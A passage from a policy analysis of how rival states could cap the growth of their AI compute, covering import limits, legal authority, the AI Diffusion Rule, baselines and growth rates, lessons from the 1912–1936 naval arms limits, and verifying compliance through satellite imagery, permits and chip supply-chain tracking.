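China's position is almost the reverse. In January 2026 Epoch AI found that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia within a year as the leading source of new AI compute in China, at least by rated speed. A Chinese promise to import fewer chips would not limit Huawei's output, and it would be hard to distinguish from Beijing's existing policy of self-reliance. The promise would still be a sacrifice for now, because Chinese production is small. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1 percent by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips. An import cap that covered memory and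 chipmaking machines as well as finished chips would also restrict part of Huawei's production.

Smuggling is the other way to evade an import cap. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Because Chinese customs registered the servers missing from Malaysia's records, Beijing could have enforced a limit on these imports better than any exporter, but a rival would have to trust Beijing's records.

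### Legal power over private builders

In the United States, a cap on installed chips would need an act of Congress, because no federal agency has clear authority to limit how many chips a company installs in the country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, has the most experience counting AI chips. But Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, points out that sales to companies operating inside the United States aren't exports, even when the buyer has a foreign parent.

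In 1990 Congress set a national ceiling on sulphur dioxide from power plants and created tradable allowances, so that the government could enforce the total without deciding what each company did. A similar law for AI chips could require a company to hold an allowance for each unit of total processing performance (TPP) it installed. The five biggest owners of compute would probably hold most of the allowances.

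A president has more freedom with imports. Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security, and in 2018 the Trump administration used it to set quotas on steel from South Korea and Brazil. To use it for a growth cap, a president would have to argue that buying too many AI chips endangers the country by alarming its rivals. That argument would be new, and chip buyers would almost certainly challenge it in court.

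State and local governments have most of the authority over data-center construction and electricity. Local governments decide on zoning and building permits, state or local agencies issue most air permits for on-site generators, and state commissions regulate the sale of power to customers. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission oversees interstate transmission and wholesale markets, which gives the federal government some influence over large grid connections but no general power to ration electricity for AI. A president who promised a limit in megawatts would need state and local officials to cooperate, unless Congress overrode them.

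Beijing could act more directly. The National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, and its provincial counterparts review the energy use of large projects before construction. The industry ministry licenses data-center operators, and state-owned companies run nearly all of the grid. Beijing has already used its control over funding to keep foreign AI chips out of state-backed data centers, and Tan reports that it was considering wider limits on chip imports. Provincial officials who compete for investment might still describe an AI data center as something else to evade a cap. A rival may also trust a Chinese order less than an American law that took much longer to pass, because Beijing could lift a cap as easily as it imposed one.

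### The country limits in the AI Diffusion Rule

The most fully drafted national limits on AI chips came from a supplier limiting other countries, rather than a state offering to limit itself. In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It set no limit on American AI chips for 18 close allies and kept the existing restrictions on China and other adversaries. Each remaining country could receive up to 790 million TPP (total processing performance) of chips from 2025 through 2027.

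Each H100 counts for 15,800 toward a country's limit, so the limit equals 50,000 H100s, the figure given in the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A government could double its limit by signing an agreement that aligned its policies on export controls, clean energy and technology security with those of the United States.

The limit was set in total processing performance (TPP), so better chips would not have loosened it. A country could have used its 790 million TPP on 50,000 H100s or about 22,000 B200s. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) document *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, the count covered exports from 1 January 2025, so the rule limited what a country added without counting the chips it already had. BIS set no allocations for later years because it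 expected security needs and the industry to change.

Together, the exemptions could allow far more chips than the limit itself. A buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a license and without reducing its country's allocation. Thirty such buyers could together have imported 51,000 H100s in one year, more than the national limit of 50,000 for three years. Companies that met strict security requirements could also become validated end users, with their own allocations. The administration put the allowance for one such company at about 320,000 advanced chips over two years. In an example from the Bureau of Industry and Security, only the chips a company buys before gaining this status count against the host country's limit. The national limit was in effect a limit on larger buyers that Washington hadn't vetted. If a state used the same structure to cap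 its own growth, a rival could learn very little from the headline number about how much compute the country could add.

The rule ended before anyone had to comply with its limits. Exporters had until mid-May 2025, but that month the Trump administration announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes protests at the time from industry and American allies. BIS formally rescinded the rule in November 2026. The rule offers a useful model of wording but no evidence that such a limit would have held. Staying below 50,000 H100s also wouldn't have shown anything about a country's intentions, because the country hadn't chosen the limit.

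### Location, owner or user

If an American company owns a data center in Malaysia and rents it to a Chinese company, the chips count as Malaysian by location, American by ownership and Chinese by use. None of the three is obviously right, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that most leading AI developers don't own the chips they use.

The biggest problem for a cap that counts computing capacity only by location is that companies can rent data centers abroad. Tan describes a $1.2 billion deal that gave China's Tencent access to 15,000 B200 chips, equivalent to about 34,000 H100s, through a Japanese cloud provider. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia. Many of the Chinese customers in Southeast Asia had contracts for five to seven years, which gave them almost as secure a supply as ownership would.

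A cap that counts only the chips located in a country can miss much of the growth in its total computing capacity. If China has 2.8 million H100-equivalents, as ChinaTalk estimates, and rents a fifth of them abroad, about 2.24 million are at home. A 20 percent cap on growth would let the domestic stock reach 2.69 million in a year. If Chinese companies also doubled their foreign rentals that year, China's total would rise by 36 percent, to about 3.8 million, without breaking the cap.

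The American license rule of November 2026 for foreign data centers that serve Chinese companies counts by user instead. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s, and applies it based on where the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. INF Tech's chips in Indonesia would be about seven times the threshold. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that suppliers have to look beyond the direct customer, since the rule also covers a firm that rents chips to train models for a Chinese company. A data center that switches to Chinese customers after installing the chips needs authorization for the change.

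Under the same rule, suppliers now need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt if their suppliers report the shipments. American officials evidently found that they had to consider both a customer's location and its nationality.

The rule's gaps would also matter for a growth cap. The threshold applies to a single data center, or to several that share work as a unit. A Chinese company could in principle rent 700 H100s from each of 20 unconnected operators and use 14,000 without any operator needing a license. Morrison Foerster already advises operators with several sites to consider separating the capacity that serves Chinese customers. Chinese companies can also still lease data centers inside the United States, according to The Straits Times'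 *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia's tech ambitions*, though its analysts doubt that large American providers would take the risk. A national cap should therefore count all the computing capacity a country's companies use, across all the operators they rent from.

An exemption by purpose is riskier still. Suppliers don't need the new license if a data center provides Chinese customers with computing only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that rank products in an online shop, but the same chips could train other models. BIS tries to address this by requiring that the system be exclusively for recommendations and that the exporter report the arrangement. A rival judging a growth cap would have no practical way to confirm from outside what the chips are used for, and would do better to count them all.

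The legal basis of the rule is uncertain too. BIS had earlier advised that providing computing capacity as a service fell outside its export regulations, and it had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, which Congress hadn't passed when BIS issued the rule. WilmerHale questions whether existing law supports all of the rule. BIS also maintains that a rule of October 2023 already covered some rentals, because it restricted exports "for an entity" with headquarters in China. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), companies had read those words differently and built data centers across Southeast Asia on that basis. A growth cap that left "a country's compute" undefined would invite the same dispute, this time between two governments that already distrusted each other.

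The count should still be based on location, because in a crisis a government can seize or redirect any chips on its own territory, whoever owns them, while a foreign host can cut off chips that the country's companies use abroad. But in peacetime, a company can train a model on chips rented abroad and then bring the model home. The safest text would therefore cap the combined TPP of all AI chips in the country and any capacity above a low threshold that its companies own or rent abroad. Some chips would then count toward two countries' totals, but this is a smaller problem than chips counting toward none, provided both governments use the same method from the first day.

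## Setting the starting point and the permitted rate

A 30 percent cap can permit very different amounts of compute, depending on which chips the state counts on the first day. Suppose country A has 10 million H100-equivalents running, another 1.5 million in warehouses or in buildings waiting for power, and 4 million on order. If A counts only the chips it has running, the cap lets it reach 13 million after a year. Counting everything delivered raises the limit to about 15 million. Counting the orders as well raises it to 20.2 million, about twice what A had running at the start. The example is realistic, since about a fifth of the chips that Epoch AI counts as sold by the end of 2025 were not yet running.

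The best starting point is the number of chips delivered, whether or not they are running. A chip in a warehouse could be running within months, so a rival would want it counted. If the cap covered only running chips, a state could stockpile others without exceeding it. Orders are a poor basis because buyers can cancel or resell them, and a government that wanted a high baseline could encourage companies to order more than they needed.

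### Projects already under way

A still has to decide what to do about the 4 million chips on order. If it exempts them, it can add them to the 3.45 million that a 30 percent cap allows in the first year, so its delivered stock can grow by 65 percent. If it counts them against the cap, they use up the first year's allowance, and A has to postpone about 550,000 of them. Its companies would keep nearly all their contracts, and the cap would apply from the first day. Cancellations become necessary only when committed projects exceed several years' allowance.

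A state that does exempt committed projects needs a strict test of commitment. According to Europe 2031, announced projects in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil total almost 24 gigawatts, about four-fifths of the world's capacity at the start of 2026. It also warns that some announced data centers may never be built. A paid chip order or a finished foundation is much better evidence of commitment than an announcement.

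Naval negotiators met the same problem in 1921, when the United States invited its rivals to Washington to negotiate limits on capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers). Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes proposed a ratio of 10 to 10 to 6 for the American, British and Japanese fleets. The State Department explained in a telegram that it had added each navy's existing strength to the work already done on its unfinished ships, and had not picked a ratio for Japan. Newspapers took this to mean that a half-built ship counted for half its tonnage.

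The Japanese delegates made their own count, which put the existing strengths of Britain, the United States and Japan at 147 to 100 to 70.5 (Nakatani, *Washington Conference 1921-1922*, 1914-1918-online, 2021). The other method of counting put Japan at 60 percent of American strength rather than 70. Much of the disagreement probably came from the unfinished ships, because the Americans had a very large building program.

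One exemption then led to others. Hughes wanted Japan to scrap the battleship *Mutsu* as unfinished, but the Japanese maintained that she was already in service. A British parliamentary answer in February 1921 gave the middle of the year as her probable completion date, well before the conference opened in November (Hansard, 1921). Japan kept her. According to *Smaller Navies*, a press report of the official statement in December 1921, Hughes said that *Mutsu* would give Japan two battleships of the latest design, so the United States would finish two of its own that were about 90 percent complete and scrap two older ones. Britain won the right to build two new ships, which it had not started when the conference met. The naval history site Navy General Board counts five battleships beyond Hughes's opening position, all because of *Mutsu*.

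### The rush before the starting date

Suppose A's compute normally grows 2.5-fold a year, and A announces that it will cap growth at 30 percent a year, starting in one year. Even without speeding up its growth before the cap began, A would have 25 million H100-equivalents at that time and could have 42.3 million three years after the announcement. If the cap had applied from the day of the announcement, the limit after three years would have been 22 million.

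The delay also rewards companies for building early. Every extra million chips that A installs before the starting date raises its limit by 2.2 million after three years of capped growth, because the percentage applies to the extra chips too. Under a rule that permits the same addition each year, an extra million chips would raise the limit by only one million.

The simplest remedy is to set a starting date no later than the announcement. The AI Diffusion Rule did this by counting exports from about two weeks before its publication. The naval powers used 12 November 1921, the day Hughes surprised the conference with his plan, as the cut-off for deciding which aircraft carriers a navy could replace early. A much earlier starting date is hard to use when compute grows this fast. Three months before the announcement, A had only about 8 million, and a 30 percent cap from that date would allow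 it 10.3 million nine months from now, hardly more than it already has.

A government can still build up quietly before it makes its offer, so a rival should look for an unusual jump in orders over the previous year or two.

### Retired chips

A cap on the total stock lets a state replace what it retires. If A retires a million H100-equivalents, it can install a million new ones in addition to its yearly growth. At first this matters little, because in a country whose compute has grown 2.5-fold a year, chips over five years old make up at most about 1 percent of the stock. After five years of 20 percent growth, however, the chips A started with could still make up 40 percent of its total.

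A state could declare chips retired and keep running them, so it should get credit for a retired chip only after inspectors have seen it destroyed. Selling chips abroad is a weaker form of retirement, since the buyer may be an ally or may rent them back to the seller. The *Treaty Between the Five Powers Concerning the Limitation of Naval Armament* (1922), negotiated at the Washington conference, barred its members from giving or selling a warship if it could then join a foreign navy. It also gave them six months to disable most of the ships they were giving up and eighteen months to dispose of them, usually by sinking or scrapping them. A cap on compute needs similar deadlines, or the old chips will keep running alongside their replacements.

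Countries that make chips also hold some that belong to foreign customers. The naval treaty let its members build warships for other countries, but they had to report each contract and could not take the ships for themselves in wartime. A chip-making country could likewise leave chips made for export out of its total if it reported them and shipped them within a few weeks.

### Percentages, equal additions and ratios

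Suppose A starts with 10 million H100-equivalents and B with 1.5 million, close to the ratio between the American and Chinese shares of compute since 2022. The table shows how much compute each would have after three years under three rules.

| Rule | A (millions) | B (millions) | Gap (millions) | A's stock as a multiple of B's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10.0 | 1.5 | 8.5 | 6.7 |
| Each grows 30% a year | 22.0 | 3.3 | 18.7 | 6.7 |
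| Each adds 2 million a year | 16.0 | 7.5 | 8.5 | 2.1 |
| B may have 60% of A's stock, and A grows 10% a year | 13.3 | 8.0 | 5.3 | 1.7 |

Equal percentage growth preserves the ratio between A's and B's stocks but more than doubles the gap, so A would prefer it. B would prefer equal additions, which preserve the gap but reduce the ratio from almost seven to about two. Adding 2 million a year means growth of 20 percent for A in the first year and 14 percent in the third, while B can grow by 133 percent in the first year.

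B would prefer equal additions even if it couldn't use its whole allowance. If it can obtain only 500,000 H100-equivalents a year, it will have 3 million after three years under either rule. But A could reach 22 million under the 30 percent cap, compared with 16 million under equal additions.

A ratio of 10 to 6 would suit B best, provided B could grow by about 75 percent a year to use its full allowance. If the two states instead fixed the ratio at its present level, the result would be the same as under equal percentage caps on growth, as long as both built everything they were allowed. A practical drawback of ratios is that an error in counting one state's chips also changes the other's limit.

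The states could compromise by agreeing to different growth rates. If A grew by 20 percent a year and B by 50 percent, B would catch up in the ninth year. But the gap would widen until the fifth year, when it would reach 13.5 million, so a government in B that judged the agreement by the gap would see its position worsen for years before it improved.

Whether the ratio or the gap matters more depends on what the rival fears. AI models have tended to improve by similar steps each time developers multiplied their training compute by the same factor. If that continues, a constant ratio should keep the difference in capability between the two states' best models roughly constant, other things being equal. But states also use compute to run finished models, and a state with a lead of 18.7 million H100-equivalents over its rival can run far more copies for weapons design or cyberattacks than one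 with a lead of 8.5 million.

Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* proposes that the United States and China limit how many gigawatts of data centers they add, while other countries remain free to build more. It argues that even this coarse limit would cause a significant delay, because self-improving AI would need massive new capacity. The proposal doesn't specify the baseline or the number of gigawatts. Equal additions in gigawatts would not add equal amounts of compute. Europe 2031 estimates that China has 11.5 percent of the world's AI compute measured in power but only about 5 percent in H100-equivalents, so a gigawatt in China provides about 40 percent as much compute as a gigawatt elsewhere.

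### How low the rate has to be

How low the permitted rate has to be depends on how fast compute would grow without a cap, and estimates differ widely. If a country with 10 million H100-equivalents grew at the 2.2-fold annual rate that Europe 2031 gives for the world today, it would have 22 million after a year. At Epoch AI's estimate of the average rate since 2022, it would have 33 million. A cap of 100 percent annual growth would permit 20 million, which is 2 million below the lower figure and 13 million below the higher one.

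Older forecasts can help narrow the range. In April 2025, Dean's *Compute Forecast*, written for the AI 2027 scenario, predicted that the world would have 18 million H100-equivalents by the end of that year. That figure falls between Epoch AI's later estimates of chips sold and chips running. Dean projected growth by multiplying a 1.35-fold yearly gain in chip efficiency by a 1.65-fold yearly gain in chip production, and he expected shortages of advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory to limit production. A rival can check each part of such a forecast, for instance by asking the few firms that make high-bandwidth memory how much they plan to produce.

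It is harder to judge how much a country gives up by accepting a cap when chips or power are already scarce. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) expects America's biggest technology companies to spend about $670 billion on computing clusters this year, but also finds that grid capacity, permitting rules and political opposition are becoming tighter constraints. An American government offering a cap would cite the spending as proof of how much it was giving up, while China would cite the shortages as evidence that growth would have slowed anyway.

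Suppose A has 10 million H100-equivalents and has ordered 8 million more for next year, but will have power for only 4 million of the new ones. Without a cap, it would reach 14 million. A 30 percent cap would limit it to 13 million, so A would give up 1 million, not the 5 million its orders suggest. Both governments should identify the scarcest input before they argue about the rate, because that input determines how much a country would grow without a cap.

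A cap that doesn't limit A during a shortage may still protect its rival if the shortage ends. If A is equally likely to reach 12 million or 20 million next year without a cap, a 13 million limit will reduce its total by either nothing or 7 million, an average of 3.5 million. However, the rival may wait years to see A give anything up.

The most convincing rate is one below every serious forecast, including the rival's own. If those forecasts range from 40 to 150 percent, a 25 percent cap would make the state give up some growth under all of them. The rate should also fall over time, because Europe 2031 forecasts a slowdown that would otherwise leave the cap without effect.

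### Churchill's naval holiday

On 18 March 1912 Winston Churchill, the minister responsible for the British navy, offered Germany a pause in battleship building. If Germany dropped the three capital ships it planned for 1913, Britain would drop five. He also threatened to build two ships for every one that Germany added to its program. As Maurer (2014) recounts, Churchill renewed the offer twice in 1913, now proposing that Britain drop four ships and Germany two. He estimated that this would save Britain £12 million and Germany £6 million over three years.

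The offer covered only ships that neither navy had started building, which avoided disputes over half-built ships. It was also numerically fair to Germany. Between 1908 and 1912, Britain had launched 29 capital ships and Germany 17. Another four British and two German ships would have widened that gap from 12 to 14 and slightly raised the ratio in Britain's favour, so a pause would have left Germany a little better off by both measures.

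Germany refused for reasons that had little to do with the numbers. Kaiser Wilhelm told Churchill that such an arrangement was possible only between allies, and he saw the subject as a challenge to his right to decide how much sea power Germany needed. The British ambassador reported that German leaders were convinced Churchill had "something up his sleeve". The German leaders also wanted a political understanding with Britain before discussing ships.

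Germany also had domestic reasons to reject the offer. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who had built the German fleet, feared that it would strengthen his opponents in parliament, where the Social Democrats had become the largest party in January 1912. A pause might also have put shipyard workers out of work. In February 1914, Tirpitz dismissed the offer as something he had read about in newspapers and said that Berlin would reject a formal one too.

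Churchill gave the Germans some grounds for suspicion. He needed the votes of Liberals who disliked naval spending, and in May 1914 he wrote to his colleagues that he expected no agreement but hoped to use the subject to counter opposition to his budget. Maurer still judges the offer sincere. A state that caps its computing partly to please its own voters may have the same trouble convincing a rival of its sincerity.

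### The Washington ratios and the race in cruisers

The Washington treaty of 1922 went much further than Churchill's offer. It stopped the building of new capital ships for ten years, with a few exceptions. It also capped the fleets that would eventually replace the existing ones at 525,000 tons each for the United States and the British Empire, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons.

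Japan's naval planners had wanted a fleet 70 percent as strong as America's, because they calculated they needed that much to win a war in the western Pacific. Admiral Kato Tomosaburo, who led the delegation, accepted 60 percent to protect Japan's finances and its relations with the United States. In return, he obtained a freeze on new fortifications across much of the Pacific, which would have left an advancing American fleet without strong forward bases.

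The treaty seemed to work well for about five years. The powers scrapped ships on schedule and cut their naval budgets, according to a history published by the U.S. Naval Institute. But the treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns without limiting how many cruisers a navy could build, and the navies soon competed in building cruisers up to those limits. If a growth cap covered only chips above a certain performance, manufacturers would have the same reason to design chips just below it.

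A conference at Geneva in 1927 failed to extend the limits, partly because Britain insisted on keeping more cruisers than the other navies. At London in 1930 Japan accepted about 70 percent of American tonnage in smaller warships overall, but little more than 60 percent in heavy cruisers. To soften this, the United States agreed not to finish its last heavy cruiser until 1938, which kept Japan's share at 72 percent in 1935. Japan's prime minister, Hamaguchi Osachi, needed the emperor's help to get the treaty approved and was shot by an assassin six weeks later.

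By then Japanese admirals who rejected the ratios were gaining control of the navy. In December 1934 Japan gave the two years' notice that the Washington treaty required. Its ambassador wrote in *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State* that his government wanted to end the ratio system but did not intend to build up its fleet. According to *Full Security*, a press text from that month, Tokyo called its share an "inferior ratio" and asked for a common upper limit instead. The other powers refused to give Japan parity, and the Japanese delegates walked out of the last conference in January 1936.

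According to the U.S. Naval Institute, most historians agree that the naval treaties improved relations and saved money while they lasted. Japan originally objected that its ratio was 10 percentage points too low. Twelve years later, its government objected to having any ratio at all. This suggests that a state may accept a lower share for a while without accepting it permanently.

### Where the naval comparison fails

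Warships had no commercial customers, so a government that cancelled a battleship saved money, apart from any shipyard wages it might have to replace. Finance ministers welcomed the treaty for that reason. When a government stops a data center, it loses tax revenue and the owner loses paying customers, so capping compute is much more expensive than pausing battleship construction.

Merchant ships are a closer comparison to AI chips, because they earned money in peacetime and navies could arm them in war. The Washington treaty did not limit their number. It only banned preparations for arming them, with an exception for strengthening decks to carry guns of up to 6 inches. A rule this simple would not work for AI chips, because a chip can switch from serving shoppers to training a military model without any visible alteration.

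Battleship fleets also changed slowly. Ships took years to build, and the treaty generally let a navy replace one only after twenty years. A rival therefore had plenty of warning before the balance shifted. By contrast, a company can fill a new data center with chips in a few months, so a ratio that two governments agreed on in January could be badly out of date by December.

Japan's planners could justify wanting a 70 percent ratio by estimating how far an American fleet would have to sail and how many ships would be left to fight when it arrived. But nobody can yet say what share of a rival's compute a state needs to be safe, so two governments bargaining over a ratio would have little to go on except their current shares.

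## Checking from outside whether growth has slowed

A rival can begin to check a growth cap long before any chips arrive, because building a large data center usually takes more than a year and leaves evidence at each stage. The table lists these stages in rough order, with approximate warning times. The times are shorter when a company converts an existing building.

| Evidence | Warning before the chips run | Does a rival need the state's cooperation? |
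|---|---|---|
| Permits and grid applications | Up to two and a half years | Yes, unless the state publishes them anyway |
| Ground clearing | One to three and a half years | No, satellites show it |
| Substations | Several months | No, unless they stand indoors |
| Cooling equipment | Two or three months | No, for most large sites |
| Heat | None | No for satellites, yes for drones |
| Power draw | None | Yes, the utility has to share its records |
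| Chip deliveries and company accounts | Weeks to months, minus the delay in publishing | No, if the suppliers publish accounts |

### From paperwork to running fans

American developers must file permits with local authorities before building. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its map of data centers uses these permits to find details that a photograph of an empty field can't show, such as the owner and the number of buildings planned. Epoch's researchers also look for sites in interconnection queues, the lists of projects waiting for a grid connection, according to Globaia's *The Build-out*. Many of these applications never lead to a building, since developers often apply in several places for one project.

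Permits are most useful when someone compares them with what has actually been built. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes such a comparison at Colossus, xAI's data center in Memphis, Tennessee. Local authorities had permitted 15 temporary gas turbines, but aerial photographs taken in spring 2025 showed 35. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October showed 12. A foreign government couldn't have flown an aircraft over the site, but it could have bought satellite images and counted the turbines.

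Outsiders see much less paperwork from China, but they do see some, such as a local government notice in September 2026 that a building on Huawei's Horinger campus in Inner Mongolia had passed its completion filing. Press reports can give earlier warning. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* describes a one-gigawatt site that would need more chips than Huawei could supply from stock. A government that meant to exceed its cap could suppress such notices and reports, but it would have more trouble hiding a large building site from satellites.

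Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) reconstructs the growth of Huawei's Horinger campus, mostly from satellite images. Crews began clearing land in October 2023. The first building was structurally complete by February 2025, and its cooling fans were turning in June. A rival watching the site would have had 20 months' warning from the clearing, or three and a half months' from the finished structure. Two more buildings were running by August 2026, bringing the campus to an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents. Horinger's timeline was fairly typical. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) gives a range of just over a year to about 3.6 years from construction to operation.

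Satellite images can also show that a builder's claims are false. In April 2025 the Emirati company Khazna announced that the steel structures of its data center in Ajman were complete. An image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. Khazna had a commercial reason to overstate its progress. If a company under a growth cap understated its progress to hide growth, similar images could expose that too.

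Analysts can make a first estimate of a site's size from its substations and cooling equipment. At Colossus, they inferred that a new substation could supply about 150 megawatts because it was as large as an existing one of that capacity. The local utility's figures confirmed this. In hot, dry countries such as the United Arab Emirates, substations may be indoors, where satellites can't see them.

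Epoch AI estimates how much power a site can use by counting its cooling units. Its estimate for Colossus was about 200 to 500 megawatts, and the published capacity is 300. That range is too wide to show whether a site complies with a precise limit, but analysts can spot new cooling units by comparing photographs from different months, and they can catch large exaggerations. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reports satellite evidence that xAI's second Memphis site had only 350 megawatts of cooling, despite claims of a gigawatt of capacity.

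Installed cooling equipment doesn't show that the chips are running. SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* describes a drone survey of a 50-megawatt building in Vineland, New Jersey, with a reported start date of October 2025. The cooling units were all on the roof, but thermal images showed them uniformly cold. SynMax, which sells this kind of monitoring, concluded that nobody had switched the building on. Ordinary satellite images can also show activity. Many satellites record each colour at a slightly different moment, so a spinning fan leaves coloured smears. Epoch AI used these smears and the cars parked outside to judge that a second Horinger building was running in May 2026. Two months earlier, the building had cooling towers but no visible vapour, and a crane still stood over it.

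Electricity records would show how heavily a site was being used. According to Epoch AI's *Data Centers*, large AI sites typically draw 60 to 80 percent of their capacity on average. A rival would need the utility to share its records, and these would not cover a site with its own generators. A steady load of 10 megawatts could also come from a smelter, a paper mill or a cryptocurrency mine. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an official count of 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, with a combined capacity of more than 10 gigawatts.

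### How small a site can escape notice

In their July 2026 paper, Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably detect data centers above about 10 megawatts, which they equate with roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, and that detection drops sharply below that size, mainly because of differences in cooling. A 10-megawatt facility fits into a building of about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. This is unusual for a building that small. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones. A data center with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits into a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units.

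The evidence for the 10-megawatt line is thin. It comes from a program by Joshua Clymer for recognising data centers in satellite images. The program recognised every site above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed all four below it, at 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. A program that recognised half of all small sites would still miss four in a row one time in 16. The sample also had no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the true limit could lie anywhere in that range.

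Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure rests on a single analysis. They consider this enough to show that a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents can be detected, but not to establish the smallest detectable site. More effort might reveal smaller ones, and intelligence agencies may have unpublished methods.

Finding a data center in a large country is also harder than recognising one in an image. The Federation of American Scientists considers satellite images poorly suited to finding unknown sites, so researchers usually start from news, permits or existing lists. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that some sites are too obscure to appear in any of these. Epoch adds that the many sites below 100 megawatts could together hold a significant amount of compute.

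All this assumes that states aren't hiding computing sites. If a state is, Koopmanschap and Barten think outsiders can't rule out concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although a site at the upper end would be difficult to conceal. The state could generate its own power, keep the site's network off the internet and dampen the vibrations that ground sensors might pick up. Nobody has studied concealment closely, and Koopmanschap and Barten consider their judgement very uncertain.

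A site is also easier to hide if its chips need less power for the same computing capacity. Horinger, which uses Huawei chips, gets about 480 H100-equivalents from each megawatt of power for its computing equipment. Colossus 2, now the world's largest AI data center, gets about 1,180 with Nvidia chips. A hidden site of 100,000 H100-equivalents would therefore need about 210 megawatts with Huawei's chips but only about 85 with those in Colossus 2, so China could hide smuggled Nvidia chips much more easily than its own.

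Better chips will make it easier to hide added computing capacity everywhere. If energy efficiency keeps improving by 40 percent a year, a 10-megawatt site that holds 10,000 H100-equivalents today could hold about 27,000 in three years and would look much the same from above.

### Known buildings and known owners

Epoch AI has tried to trace the world's AI chips to the buildings that house them and to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the facilities Epoch mapped held 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million H100-equivalents, while Epoch could trace 15.7 million, or 78 percent, to an owning company.

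The 15 percent was originally a share of a smaller total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* counted about 2.5 million H100-equivalents at 13 large American sites, out of roughly 15 million delivered worldwide. Those sites would hold only about 12 percent of a 20.2 million total. The count covered only the largest and most visible sites, so the figure doesn't measure how much a determined search could find.

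By September 2026 the map had grown to cover an estimated 44 percent of global AI compute across 86 sites, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and by the end of November it had 99 sites. A small research group using public sources had roughly tripled the map's coverage in less than a year, even though the world's stock of AI compute was growing fast. An intelligence agency could presumably do better. But the map still leaves out more than half of the world's AI compute.

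Chip ownership can be estimated from financial data, without photographs. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip ownership starts with Nvidia's accounts, which indicate that five big American companies provided around half of its revenue from flagship AI chips between 2023 and 2025. Epoch divides that half among the five using analysts' estimates and each company's capital spending. The results don't show where the chips are.

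The 4.5 million H100-equivalents without a named owner include 1.12 million that Epoch AI attributes to China as a whole. The other 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of the remainder, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for. They treat that figure as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster.

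A million missing H100-equivalents would matter far more in China than in the United States. They would add about 7 percent to an American stock of around 15 million, but would nearly double the 1.12 million that Epoch's ownership data lists for China. The Chinese total leaves out smuggled chips and isn't broken down by company, so an analyst can't compare it with what each company spends.

Buildings are also less useful as evidence in China, because most of the sites that Epoch AI names are American. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) counts 633 large and very large data centers in China in 2023, before the biggest wave of AI construction. Any of them might now hold AI chips, and when a company converts an existing building, there is no newly cleared ground for a satellite to photograph.

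The Chinese government has published a target for national computing capacity of 300 exaflops of 32-bit computing by 2025. The target covers ordinary servers and supercomputers as well as AI chips, so it doesn't show how much AI compute the country has. About 4.5 million H100s could reach that speed, which is close to the highest outside estimate of China's AI compute, but the similarity may be a coincidence.

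### Following chips from the factory

Many specialists would rather track chips than search for data centers. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect tracking chips to be more reliable, because secret data centers may be hard to find and a single training run could be split across several small ones. The chip supply chain, by contrast, depends on very few companies.

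Outside observers can start with the supply of parts, which limits how many chips a company can make. If a chip needs eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory and its maker received 8 million stacks, the maker can't have finished more than a million chips. TSMC's packaging capacity sets another limit. Sales revenue provides a separate check. A company that earned $30 billion from chips with an average price of $30,000 sold about a million of them. If the average price was really $25,000, it sold 1.2 million, so a modest mistake about price can change the estimate by 20 percent.

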